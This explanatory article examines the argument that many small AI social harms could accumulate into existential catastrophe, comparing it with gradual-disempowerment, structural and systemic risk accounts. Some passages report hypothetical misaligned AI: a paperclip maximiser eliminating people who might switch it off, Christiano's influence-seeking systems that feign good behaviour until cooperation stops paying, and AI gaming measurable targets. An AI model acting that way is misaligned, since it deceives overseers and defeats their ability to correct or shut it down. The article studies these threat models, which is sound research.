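# Gradual accumulation of small AI harms as a path to catastrophe

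## AI safety, AI ethics and existential risk

Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe for humanity without any single disastrous event. They think many smaller harms would weaken society over the years, until it broke under a shock that it could once have survived. The argument connects two kinds of danger that most people who study AI treat separately. The first includes software that wrongly marks families as likely benefit cheats, as happened in the Netherlands. The second includes an AI system taking control of the world from humans, which so far exists only in thought experiments.

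### A benefits scandal and an imagined takeover

The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study, up to 96% for households on low incomes. It pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement afterwards, so a family may have to pay money back. In 2013 the tax office, which runs the scheme, began to screen applications with software called the risk classification model. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International reconstructed how the model worked from government documents and an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority.

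The tax office had developed the model from past applications, some correct and some incorrect. The software scored each new application by adding points for every risk factor that applied, out of several dozen. It approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who could label the applicant a fraudster but had no information about why the score was high. Not having Dutch citizenship was one of the factors that raised an applicant's score.

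The harm that followed came as much from the rules around the software as from the software itself. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a family. The tax office could reclaim everything it had paid because of a missing signature, and the total could reach tens of thousands of euros. If an accused parent owed more than €3,000, officials added a finding of intent or gross negligence without checking it, and that finding ruled out repayment in instalments. The tax office also had to seize enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to keep seizing money whether or not the accusations were right. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Some lost their jobs or homes, and some marriages ended. The cabinet resigned over the affair in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax office €2.75 million for its handling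 of data on applicants' dual nationality, which it called discriminatory, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

Nobody has a firm count of the families wronged in the Dutch benefits scandal. Amnesty International wrote of tens of thousands. By March 2026, 69,000 people had applied for compensation and the government had recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Three months later the newspaper NRC, relying on seven people close to the operation and on internal emails and memos, reported that at least 20,000 of those compensated had not been victims. The finance ministry did not explicitly deny this, but replied that nobody could draw a sound conclusion without reassessing every file, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits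 scandal, sources say* (2026). If NRC's sources are right, at most about 24,000 of the people compensated were victims. These figures do not show how much of their suffering was due to the algorithm, which Amnesty International describes as a small but important part of the scandal.

The second kind of danger has no documented cases. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells its best-known illustration, a thought experiment popularised by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone gives a superintelligent system, one more capable than human beings, the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. People might switch the system off, which would mean fewer paperclips, so the system has a reason to get rid of people. Human bodies also contain matter that could become paperclips. The result is a world full of paperclips and empty of people, although the system has no malice towards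 them.

The story depends on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, so a very clever machine need not have sensible aims. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals tend to call for the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Kasirzadeh also describes a variant that goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In it, the machine's task is to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and it takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers for the job.

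By late 2026, more than a billion people were using AI, and the most capable systems often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Methods for making such systems act as their developers intend remained imperfect.

### What makes a risk existential

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity or an irreversible decline in its potential. An existential risk is the possibility of such a catastrophe. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, used a broader definition that covers all intelligent life originating on Earth, so it would not count as a loss merely because humans evolved into another species. Kasirzadeh refers only to "humanity", as is usual in the debate about AI.

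The second half of the definition matters more than the first for the argument about small harms. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) gives three examples in which people survive. In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced technology never returns. In the second, a totalitarian regime uses technology to control the whole world permanently. In the third, climate change permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support. Bostrom calls outcomes like the first "unrecovered collapse", meaning that humanity loses much of its economic and technological capability and never regains it.

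The word "never" makes a definition of existential catastrophe awkward to apply. Someone writing shortly after a global tyranny had taken power could not know whether it would last, or therefore whether an existential catastrophe had occurred. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on expected loss, the loss that the evidence at the time gives reason to expect, rather than the loss that actually follows. Under either approach, people can speak of the risk beforehand, since that requires only a high chance of permanent loss.

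Researchers usually separate existential risks from other risks by two measures: scope, or how many people a disaster would reach, and severity, or whether they could recover. Bostrom drew a simple version of the grid in *Existential Risks*, a paper of 2002, with an example in each box:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | a stolen car | a fatal car crash |
| Local | a recession in one country | genocide |
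| Global | thinning of the ozone layer | existential risk |

"Endurable" in this grid covers even great destruction, so long as people can recover from it or find ways to cope. By 2013 Bostrom had added rows for harm that reaches many or nearly all future generations, and had replaced "terminal" with "crushing", which includes a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. Existential risks are still in the corner of the grid where scope and severity are both highest. Genocide alone does not qualify, however grave the crime, because the grid measures how much of humanity's future is at stake.

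The paperclip machine belongs in the corner of the classification where harm is widest in scope and terminal, and the Dutch scandal belongs far from it. The scandal affected one country, and the state could try to repair some of the damage. It cancelled the victims' public debts, and parents received on average more than 40,000 euros after a full assessment, according to Rijksoverheid. "Recoverable" here describes the society, not every person in it. Some of the children went into care, as NL Times notes, and money does not give a family those years back. Public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia also use AI to look for benefit fraud, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. Wider use alone would not change the classification, because the same injustice in five countries would be larger in scope but no more terminal.

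Social harm is damage from AI to people or institutions that falls far short of catastrophe. Some writers prefer the terms "ethical risk" or "social risk", which Kasirzadeh uses interchangeably. Kasirzadeh's list of these harms includes discrimination, manipulation, false information at scale, leaks of personal data, mass surveillance, the energy used to train AI, and job losses from automation. It also includes deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks and armed drones.

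In a 2020 passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, the philosopher Toby Ord takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and excludes combinations of events that are bad only in sum. This bears on whether an accumulation of small AI harms could count as a catastrophe. Kasirzadeh treats the passage as a clear statement of the conventional view that existential disasters arrive suddenly.

That reading goes slightly further than Ord's wording requires. He stipulates what counts as a catastrophe but doesn't restrict what may cause it. A society that had been weakening for decades could still have a decisive moment, when the last shock arrived. In an example from Greaves, someone helps a stranger across the road, and the small delay changes who meets whom and which children are later born, leading a century later to a permanent world tyranny. It is more natural to say that this harmless act caused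 a catastrophe than that it was one. Similarly, a biased benefits system could contribute to an existential catastrophe without being one, which is consistent with Ord's stipulation.

The possibility that helping a stranger across a road will lead to tyranny a century later is no reason to avoid helping, because nobody could foresee the connection and refusing might just as easily lead to the same end. One remedy Greaves discusses is to count an act as bringing about a catastrophe only if the causal chain is reasonably predictable or would survive small changes in the circumstances. Small AI harms are a reason for alarm about humanity's future only if the chain from them to collapse meets one of these conditions.

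### Two research fields

AI safety research focuses mainly on preventing severe harm from capable AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. AI ethics focuses mainly on fairness, accountability, transparency and present injustice in AI. Both have precursors in the ethics of technology, the social study of science and safety engineering, but they took shape as distinct fields from the mid-2010s, when AI systems were coming into practical use. This account comes from *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which is based on a survey and interviews of researchers from both fields.

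AI safety began with the problem of alignment, or how to make an AI system behave as people intend, which its researchers often state mathematically. A typical question is how to stop a very capable system from resisting when its operators try to switch it off. The field grew out of writings by Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines that match or surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky set out many of the early ideas in blog posts, and the field is still somewhat informal. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) tried to collect its papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, they found that it has no peer-reviewed conference of its own. They had to search the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers, because much new work appears on blogs and forums or as preprints (papers posted before peer review).

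AI ethics grew out of older research on how algorithms affect society, and it gained momentum once AI products began to cause harm that people could document. Its conferences FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (AI, ethics and society) both began in 2018 and had published 1,775 papers between them by July 2025. Researchers in this field more often interview or work with the people a system affects, and they also test the systems themselves. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well commercially important face-analysis techniques recognised different people, and found error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for white men, according to Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023).

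One difference between the fields is that ethics researchers mostly study harms that have already occurred, while safety researchers mostly try to anticipate harms from abilities that AI is still acquiring. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, irreproducible results and weak governance, though they also classed 95.4% of the papers they examined as disengaged from the tensions between the two fields. Some of the division is political. Critics of AI safety object to its ties with effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and with longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They argue that these ties made the field uniform in outlook and closed to outsiders, and that its focus on technology pushed the social effects of AI aside. Bo and colleagues report that AI safety has since broadened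 to include work on governance and on the wider systems in which people use AI.

A 2023 CNN interview illustrates the separation between AI ethics and existential risk. Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, had worked on a paper about the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Google dismissed her in late 2020 after a dispute over the paper, though the company maintained that she had resigned. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began to warn publicly about AI. He told CNN's Jake Tapper that he was worried about machines "getting control over us", as Korn reports in *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'*. When Tapper raised Gebru's case, Hinton answered that her concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines becoming more intelligent than people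 and taking over. Later that month, he joined more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Hinton's remark was a comparison, though people often repeat it as if he had dismissed bias. When Rolling Stone asked whether he stood by the remark, he replied that bias and discrimination "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently", but that the replacement of humanity by smarter machines was the more serious threat. The magazine's writer objected that racism and sexism made worse by AI are an existential concern too. The writer used "existential" to mean a threat to the lives people are living now, while Hinton meant a threat to whether humanity keeps control of its future at all.

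Hinton's ranking is hard to fault, in his sense of the word, if the harms are compared one at a time. Neither a prejudiced language model nor an unjust tax office would end civilisation. But this comparison leaves out any effect the lesser harms might have on the likelihood of the greater one. Kasirzadeh, who cites Hinton's remark as an example of the usual division between the two, argues that such an effect is a serious possibility.

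## The argument that small AI harms can add up to catastrophe

Kasirzadeh contrasts two hypotheses about AI catastrophe. The decisive hypothesis, which is the usual view, is about superintelligent systems and defines the existential risk from them as the possibility of "abrupt large-scale events" that lead to an existential catastrophe. The accumulative hypothesis, the alternative, is about AI of every kind. On this view, existential risk builds up through "a series of lower-severity disruptions" over a long period. The disruptions erode society's resilience, which is its capacity to absorb a shock and keep working, until one more shock, the trigger, causes an unrecoverable collapse.

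Both hypotheses could be true, and Kasirzadeh regards them as complementary. The trigger on the accumulative path might even be a very capable AI system that a healthier society would have stopped. The decisive path does not require a superintelligence, since a system with narrow but extremely dangerous abilities could cause the same kind of sudden disaster.

A graph in the paper plots the severity of the risk against time. The line for the decisive path shoots up past the level that marks an existential catastrophe. The line for the accumulative path zigzags upward, with dips for "potential local recoveries", and eventually crosses the same level. The time axis has no units because the pace of either process is uncertain.

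### How a small disturbance could grow

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis to explain how the two paths work. A system here is a set of connected parts whose interactions can produce results that no part would produce alone. Researchers have used the approach to study how shocks spread between banks and how the climate might pass a tipping point. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four stages in such a process: perturbation, propagation, cascade and transition.

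A perturbation is an initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model. It propagates when it spreads through the connections between parts of a system. For example, the bug may affect other programs that rely on the faulty model's output, much as a small trading error can set off a chain of automated responses in a financial market.

In a cascade, the effects grow as they spread. For example, when one power station fails, others have to carry its load and may fail in turn. Kasirzadeh describes two ways this could happen with AI. One system's mistake could get larger as other systems build on it, or a disturbance could travel in a circle and come back stronger each time. The second is an example of reinforcing feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change.

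The transition comes at a threshold, past which a small change produces a large one that is hard to reverse. Kasirzadeh compares this to a glass shattering under increasing pressure. Kasirzadeh does not estimate where any such threshold lies for society.

Many disturbances never get that far because they provoke a response that reduces them, which systems theorists call balancing feedback. For example, predators that multiply too fast run short of prey, and their numbers fall again.

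Kasirzadeh applies the four stages to a world of economic, political and military subsystems. In the economy, AI may widen inequality by bringing most of its gains to people who already have the money to adapt. In politics, a government may increase surveillance and respond to citizens' resistance with still more, which weakens democratic institutions. Military uses of AI affect the rivalry between states and the direction of AI research. Problems in any of these subsystems can spread to the others.

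### Three differences between the paths

On the decisive path, the disturbance comes from a single superintelligent system with the wrong goal, while on the accumulative path it comes from many AI systems, none of which has to be especially intelligent. The software in the Dutch benefits scandal, for example, only added up points for risk factors.

They also differ in how the disturbance spreads. The paperclip machine can affect every important part of the world more or less at once, including factories, power grids and markets. Ordinary AI systems affect particular clusters of people and institutions. The Dutch software, for instance, harmed families who had claimed childcare money. Damage on the accumulative path therefore has to spread from one cluster to another, and Kasirzadeh supposes that it grows as it spreads.

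The last difference is how the catastrophe develops. A superintelligent system that acquires more computing power becomes better at acquiring still more, while people become less able to stop it. Kasirzadeh assumes that this process has no natural limit like the one scarce prey places on predators. On the accumulative path, such limits exist at first but weaken as the harms pile up, so each new disruption is more likely to make earlier ones worse and society is less likely to correct it.

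This last difference concerns the approach to the catastrophe, since the final moments could be sudden on either path. It also makes the accumulative hypothesis harder to test, because researchers would have to measure how well a society still corrects its mistakes as well as count them.

### A thought experiment set in 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative path with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The figures for 2040 are part of the story, not forecasts.

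In this version of 2040, AI assistants help people make decisions and keep them company, and AI agents run much of industry. Mirrors and refrigerators exchange data over the internet. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public information so unreliable that rational debate is nearly impossible. Each successful manipulation leaves people more open to the next. People struggle to tell real documents from fabricated ones, or a friend's message from an imitation.

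Criminals have hacked household devices and linked them into large networks that can attack power grids and communications. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Mass surveillance has spread from authoritarian states to democracies, and people change how they behave because they might be watched. Privacy breaches are routine, and AI systems single out some groups for unjustified scrutiny.

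Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Universal basic income has not made up for the losses, partly because companies resist the taxes that would pay for it. The richest 0.1% of people own more than 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into one bloc led by the United States and another centred on China. AI trading systems react to one another so quickly that they can make markets unstable.

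Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits critical power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. The harms of the previous years now affect what happens next:

| Harm | Effect after the attack |
|---|---|
| Manipulation | Divisive stories that people already believe help turn the blackout into civil unrest and hamper efforts to restore order. |
| Insecurity | Years of worsening cyberattacks lead up to the attack itself. |
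| Surveillance and eroded trust | Low trust adds to the general dysfunction and makes a coordinated response harder. |
| Economic destabilisation | Fragile markets collapse, and the losses lead to protests and riots. |
| Rights infringement | Kasirzadeh lists it among the converging causes but gives it no separate effect. |

Small faults in AI systems also become serious in the turmoil and spread through healthcare and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to act together. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, in which some states or armed groups may use AI weapons without legal limits. By the end of Kasirzadeh's story, recovery is "extremely challenging" and irreversible collapse is a real possibility.

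The harms do not contribute equally. Without the hacked devices there might be no attack, and without the propaganda there might be less unrest. The engineered pathogens play no part after the blackout. Rights infringement, the category closest to the Dutch scandal and to much of AI ethics, has the weakest connection to the catastrophe. The story does not include one, though a reader could guess, for example, that people whom the authorities have treated unjustly would be less willing to follow instructions in an emergency.

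The scenario also lacks a comparison with the same attack on a world with calmer politics, sounder markets and more trust. A blackout across three continents would be a terrible shock to any society, so a reader cannot tell how much of the disaster is due to the size of the attack and how much to the earlier decline, on which the accumulative hypothesis depends.

Some parts of the story have become less remote since Kasirzadeh wrote it. On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers took control of internet-connected refrigeration in hundreds of French supermarkets. *AI researcher warns cyberattacks could take down power, banking and water*, published by Tom's Guide, reports that temperatures in some units reached 122°F (50°C), food spoiled, and some stores reported fires. Nobody has confirmed that the hackers used AI. Andreas Stuhlmüller, who runs the AI company Elicit, thinks AI-powered attacks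 on power grids, water supplies or financial systems are plausible within a year. Tom's Guide found no evidence that an attack that could disable all of these at once was imminent, and noted that taking over a refrigerator's controls does not make it easy to take over a grid. Two months earlier, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported a wave of attacks on utilities.

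These reports make the trigger more believable, but they have little bearing on whether bias, manipulation and surveillance would leave society less able to survive it.

### The argument in five premises

Kasirzadeh presents the argument through hypotheses and a story, not as numbered steps. Its structure is easier to examine as five premises and a conclusion:

1. AI causes many social harms, each far short of catastrophe.
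2. Enough of these harms persist and feed one another faster than people repair them.
3. Together they reduce society's resilience.
4. A shock that society would once have survived then causes a general collapse.
5. The collapse is unrecoverable.

Conclusion: some social harms are causes of existential risk.

The conclusion is limited to some social harms because Kasirzadeh does not think every social harm has existential implications. It is also a claim about risk, so premises 2 to 5 don't have to be probable, as long as there is a large enough chance that they are all true. If there is, research on social harms is also research on existential risk, which is why Kasirzadeh thinks AI safety and AI ethics should not work separately.

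Let *s* be the chance that a severe shock occurs during a given period, and *c* the chance that such a shock leads to unrecoverable collapse. The existential risk from such shocks is then *s* × *c*. Suppose, for illustration, that *s* is 10% and that social harms from AI raise *c* from 0.1% to 1%. The existential risk then rises tenfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, although society would still very probably survive.

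AI can also raise *s* by making severe shocks more common. An AI tool that helps criminals attack power grids raises *s* even if society remains just as resilient. Premises 3 and 4 are about *c*. In the MISTER scenario, both *s* and *c* rise, because AI makes the attack possible and also weakens the society it hits. Kasirzadeh does not estimate either number and identifies measuring accumulating risk as a problem for later research.

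### The evidence for each premise

Premise 1 has the strongest support. Kasirzadeh cites research on biased AI systems, along with surveillance cases documented by journalists and a committee of the European Parliament. Opposition politicians in Greece had their phones hacked, and targets of the Pegasus spyware in Poland included civil society groups. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gives more recent evidence from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm and near-harm from AI, which lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. Part of this 55% increase may come from wider use of AI or more thorough reporting. The totals also don't show how serious each incident was or whether it was remedied.

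The evidence is much thinner for premise 2, which is about whether people put things right. The studies of cascades that Kasirzadeh cites are about power grids, automated trading and abstract networks. They establish that a local failure can spread and grow, but not that discrimination makes manipulation worse, or that either outpaces attempts to repair it.

Kasirzadeh therefore relies partly on an analogy with climate change, in which individual greenhouse gas emissions seem minor but together can change the climate irreversibly. The analogy shows that individually harmless contributions can be dangerous in total. But greenhouse gases add up because they mix in one atmosphere, where much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. A biased benefits system in one country and a deepfake in another share nothing like the atmosphere. Their harms add up only if one makes the other worse or both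 weaken the same institution, and only evidence about AI and society can establish that.

In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) look for such evidence in everyday use. They use "accumulative AI risk" more narrowly than Kasirzadeh, to mean risk that develops as people and institutions use AI repeatedly, and they do not claim that this risk is existential. In one example, someone keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and breaks no rule, but over many conversations the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and make other views harder to consider.

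This example is also hypothetical, and Li and colleagues present it as a pattern to investigate. They explain that it would be hard to confirm because, if someone becomes lonelier while using an assistant, the assistant may have caused the loneliness, the loneliness may have led the person to use it, or both. Observing the change over time does not show which of these happened. Repeated use can also do good, and they mention studies in which people felt less lonely for a while after using AI companions.

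The other half of premise 2 is the speed of repair. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the feedback in Kasirzadeh's scenario is only reinforcing, and that society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. This is too strong, because the zigzag line on Kasirzadeh's graph allows for temporary recoveries, and Kasirzadeh's paper describes a capacity for self-correction that diminishes with time. Citizens in the scenario also resist surveillance, but this only leads to more surveillance.

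However, Jedlička is right about the scenario itself. By 2040, nobody in it has won a court case against a surveillance programme or voted out a government that allowed one, and no strike has slowed the loss of jobs. The Dutch scandal had both kinds of feedback, since the tax office's rules made families' debts worse and the state later began to make amends. The repair was slow and incomplete, but one such case doesn't establish premise 2, which requires new harm to exceed repair across society for a long time.

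Some of Kasirzadeh's evidence for premise 3 is weaker than the paper suggests. Kasirzadeh cites a study as documenting self-censorship in several societies, "correlating directly" with the introduction of AI surveillance systems. The study, *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* (Murray, Fussey and colleagues, 2023), is based on interviews with 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe. It includes no numerical analysis and reports no such correlation. The researchers chose people who had experienced surveillance or strongly suspected it, including opposition politicians, journalists and human rights defenders. The surveillance combined digital methods with older ones such as informers, and the researchers considered it impossible to separate the effect of any one technique.

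The interviews also bear on resilience. People described censoring themselves, avoiding anyone they thought the state was watching, and losing trust in fellow activists. One activist had given up organising large demonstrations and now protested only with a small group of trusted friends. If surveillance has this effect more widely, it weakens one of the ways a society corrects its mistakes, which supports premise 2 as well as premise 3. Murray and colleagues found the accounts from the two countries strikingly similar. They also cite British and American research suggesting similar effects, but consider it unclear how strong the effect would be in less authoritarian countries.

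Financial crises are a better model for lost resilience. The philosopher Vredenburgh, who restates Kasirzadeh's argument under the name "aggregative" risk, uses them as the standard example. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. The system still looked sound, and nobody noticed or corrected its growing weakness. When reserves had fallen far enough, a shock that the banks could once have absorbed spread from one to the next.

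This is a real case of the pattern that premises 3 and 4 describe, which makes the argument more credible as a general account of how complicated systems fail. But unlike social trust, a bank's reserves are a single quantity that an inspector can look up. The example doesn't show whether AI is reducing anything in society that serves the same function as those reserves.

Kasirzadeh's second analogy, the build-up of nuclear weapons, gives less support to premise 4, the claim that an otherwise survivable shock would bring down a weakened society. On this account, each addition to the stockpiles slightly raises international tension and with it the risk of catastrophic conflict. This makes a shock more likely but does not make society less able to withstand one, so in the arithmetic above it raises *s* and leaves *c* unchanged. Vredenburgh instead uses nuclear war to illustrate decisive risk,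 since a few people control the weapons and could start the war deliberately. Kasirzadeh's own support for premise 4 therefore comes mostly from the MISTER scenario.

The support for premise 5 comes almost entirely from the scenario. Kasirzadeh adds only that today's world is more tightly connected than any civilisation that collapsed in the past. The financial example does not support this premise, because banking systems have recovered from their crises. Kasirzadeh also mentions a weaker version of the hypothesis, about catastrophic instead of existential risk, which does not need premise 5. A collapse that lasted for decades and then ended would confirm this weaker version and give governments ample reason to take small AI harms seriously.

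## How it differs from other accounts of slow or systemic AI risk

Other researchers have described slow or indirect routes from AI to catastrophe, some years before Kasirzadeh. Their accounts overlap with the accumulative hypothesis but differ on what builds up and whether society has to break down. Some also require far more capable AI than others.

### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that could happen without anything breaking down. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, they argue, partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but mainly because these systems cannot run without people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour, so businesses need people both as customers and as workers.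 Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, businesses and governments would need people much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to "rentier states", whose governments live on income such as oil revenue and have less reason to listen to their citizens. The pressures also reinforce one another, because companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying for laws that let them replace more. Even the obvious remedy of taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income could backfire, because citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed them.

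In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might be richer than they are today but control a shrinking share of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people would eventually struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy. The loss of influence would be permanent and could end in extinction.

On the accumulative path, institutions weaken until they fail, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that "may continue functioning but cease to depend on human participation". They regard collapse as a safeguard because, in the past, a society that failed to meet basic human needs eventually fell apart, which limited how badly it could treat its people. AI could remove that limit by keeping such a society running. Making society more resilient therefore does not protect against gradual disempowerment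 and might prolong it.

The individual steps need not be harmful either. If a company replaces its accountants with cheaper software and its customers are satisfied, nobody would report an incident. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to track measures such as AI's share of economic output and the proportion of major business decisions that AI systems make. Their argument requires AI that can outcompete people in almost every role, but not a sudden advance or a system that seeks power. The argument is hard to test because, as they acknowledge, no known society has been able to do without human labour and thought.

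The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar loss of control six years earlier, in *What failure looks like* (2019). He starts from the fact that machine learning is best at goals that people can easily measure. For instance, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes, so a police force that relied on powerful AI to improve its figures might end up suppressing complaints. As more of society came to work this way, the figures would look good while people lost the ability to influence where society was going. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and there might never be a moment when most people agreed that something had gone wrong.

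### Fragile systems and a sudden shock

Christiano's other scenario, "going out with a bang", is closer to accumulative risk. Training might produce AI systems that seek influence, and these would behave well as long as doing so gained them influence. Society would come to depend on automation. Then a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack would cause some automated systems to fail, which would put others in unfamiliar conditions where they would fail too. Once the damage was too great for people to recover from, the influence-seeking systems would no longer have a reason to cooperate.

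This scenario has a build-up, a trigger and a cascade, as the accumulative path does. But the build-up consists of growing dependence on machines and growing machine influence, rather than discrimination, surveillance or distrust. People can usually rebuild after an ordinary breakdown, but here they would face powerful AI systems that they probably could not get rid of. Christiano therefore has a reason to expect the loss to be permanent, which is what premise 5 of the accumulative argument most needs. However, his reason depends on a much stronger assumption about what AI systems will be like.

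The two accounts also have different implications for fixing small problems. On the accumulative hypothesis, fixing small harms makes society safer. Christiano thinks that people who deal well with small failures may never experience a medium-sized one, and so may get no clear warning before the catastrophe.

The closest forerunner of the accumulative hypothesis covers existential risks of every kind. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, argued that researchers had concentrated too much on spectacular threats that could destroy humanity directly. They borrowed a formula from the study of disasters:

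existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger, vulnerability is a weakness in the society it threatens, and exposure is the contact between them. For example, an earthquake is a hazard, badly built houses are vulnerable to it, and those in an earthquake zone are exposed to it. Nobody can put reliable numbers into the formula, but it multiplies the three terms because a danger needs all of them. A severe enough hazard can cause an existential catastrophe almost regardless of how well people have prepared, while a minor one can do so only if society is already fragile. In the arithmetic used earlier, the hazard corresponds roughly to *s*, the chance of a severe shock, while vulnerability and exposure determine *c*, the chance that the shock leads to unrecoverable collapse.

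Liu and colleagues also anticipated Kasirzadeh's point about AI, suggesting that unemployment from automation, widespread cyberattacks and computer-generated propaganda might damage international cooperation so badly that countries could no longer deal with other existential risks. However, their idea of vulnerability is much broader than accumulated harm. It includes weaknesses that have always existed, such as the human need for food and air, and weaknesses people maintain on purpose, such as software flaws that intelligence services keep secret for their own use. Accumulative risk is the special case in which many AI harms gradually create the vulnerability.

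### AI as a cause of other disasters

AI might also make some other catastrophe more likely. Ord uses the term "existential risk factor" for anything that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, or makes people less able to respond to one, even if it isn't one itself. A war between great powers is the standard example, because it could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones.

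*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that existing AI may already be a risk factor. For example, American fears of falling behind China in AI could start an arms race even if they are exaggerated. Such a race would discourage cooperation, make developers less careful and take money from work on other dangers. Large technology companies can also be hard for governments to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make online platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

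Any social harm that contributes to accumulative risk is an existential risk factor, but a risk factor does not have to accumulate. One convincing piece of AI propaganda could ruin the response to a pandemic in a society that was otherwise functioning well. The five-premise argument concludes only that some social harms cause existential risk, and the risk-factor argument can support that conclusion without premise 2, which has little evidence. The stronger claim that the danger grows because harms persist and reinforce one another still depends on premise 2.

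AI could increase one kind of risk without raising existential risk overall. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen leave AI's benefits almost entirely aside and do not estimate its net effect. Liu and colleagues give an example that shows why the net effect is hard to estimate. Better AI surveillance might help catch someone who was engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a dictatorship control its people, or reveal the location of nuclear weapons that a country relies on to deter attack.

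*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which introduced the idea of structural risk, also uses nuclear weapons as its main example. People usually divide AI risks into misuse, where someone uses AI to do harm, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Both categories concentrate on the last step before the harm. A structural perspective also considers how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Some historians think that European railways contributed to the First World War in this way, even though the trains worked as intended, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Similarly, a country that feared AI could locate its missiles might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, and the war that followed might not involve any AI.

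Structural pressures can also contribute to what looks like an accident. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person. It had detected the victim early enough to stop, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the project.

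Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to know why the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The comparison would suit accumulative risk equally well, but structural risk is a way of looking for causes. The harms need not accumulate, since a single new technology for tracking submarines could change the incentives of every nuclear power, and the result need not be existential, since the Uber crash killed one person.

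"Systemic risk" is an even broader term. In finance it usually means the risk that a whole system, rather than one of its parts, will break down, whether quickly or slowly. The European Union's AI Act applies the term to the most capable general-purpose AI models, which it identifies mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) object in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that this could miss a smaller system that important infrastructure depends on. Grey and Segerie (2025) divide systemic risks into decisive and accumulative ones in *The AI Risk Spectrum*. Their accumulative group includes "value lock-in", in which AI makes today's moral and political views permanent. This requires no trigger or collapse, so they use "accumulative" more loosely than Kasirzadeh does.

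| Account | What builds up | Does it need a trigger? | End state | Does it need advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulative risk | Social harms that reduce resilience | Yes | Unrecoverable collapse | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replacement of people by AI | No | Permanent loss of human influence, possibly extinction | Yes |
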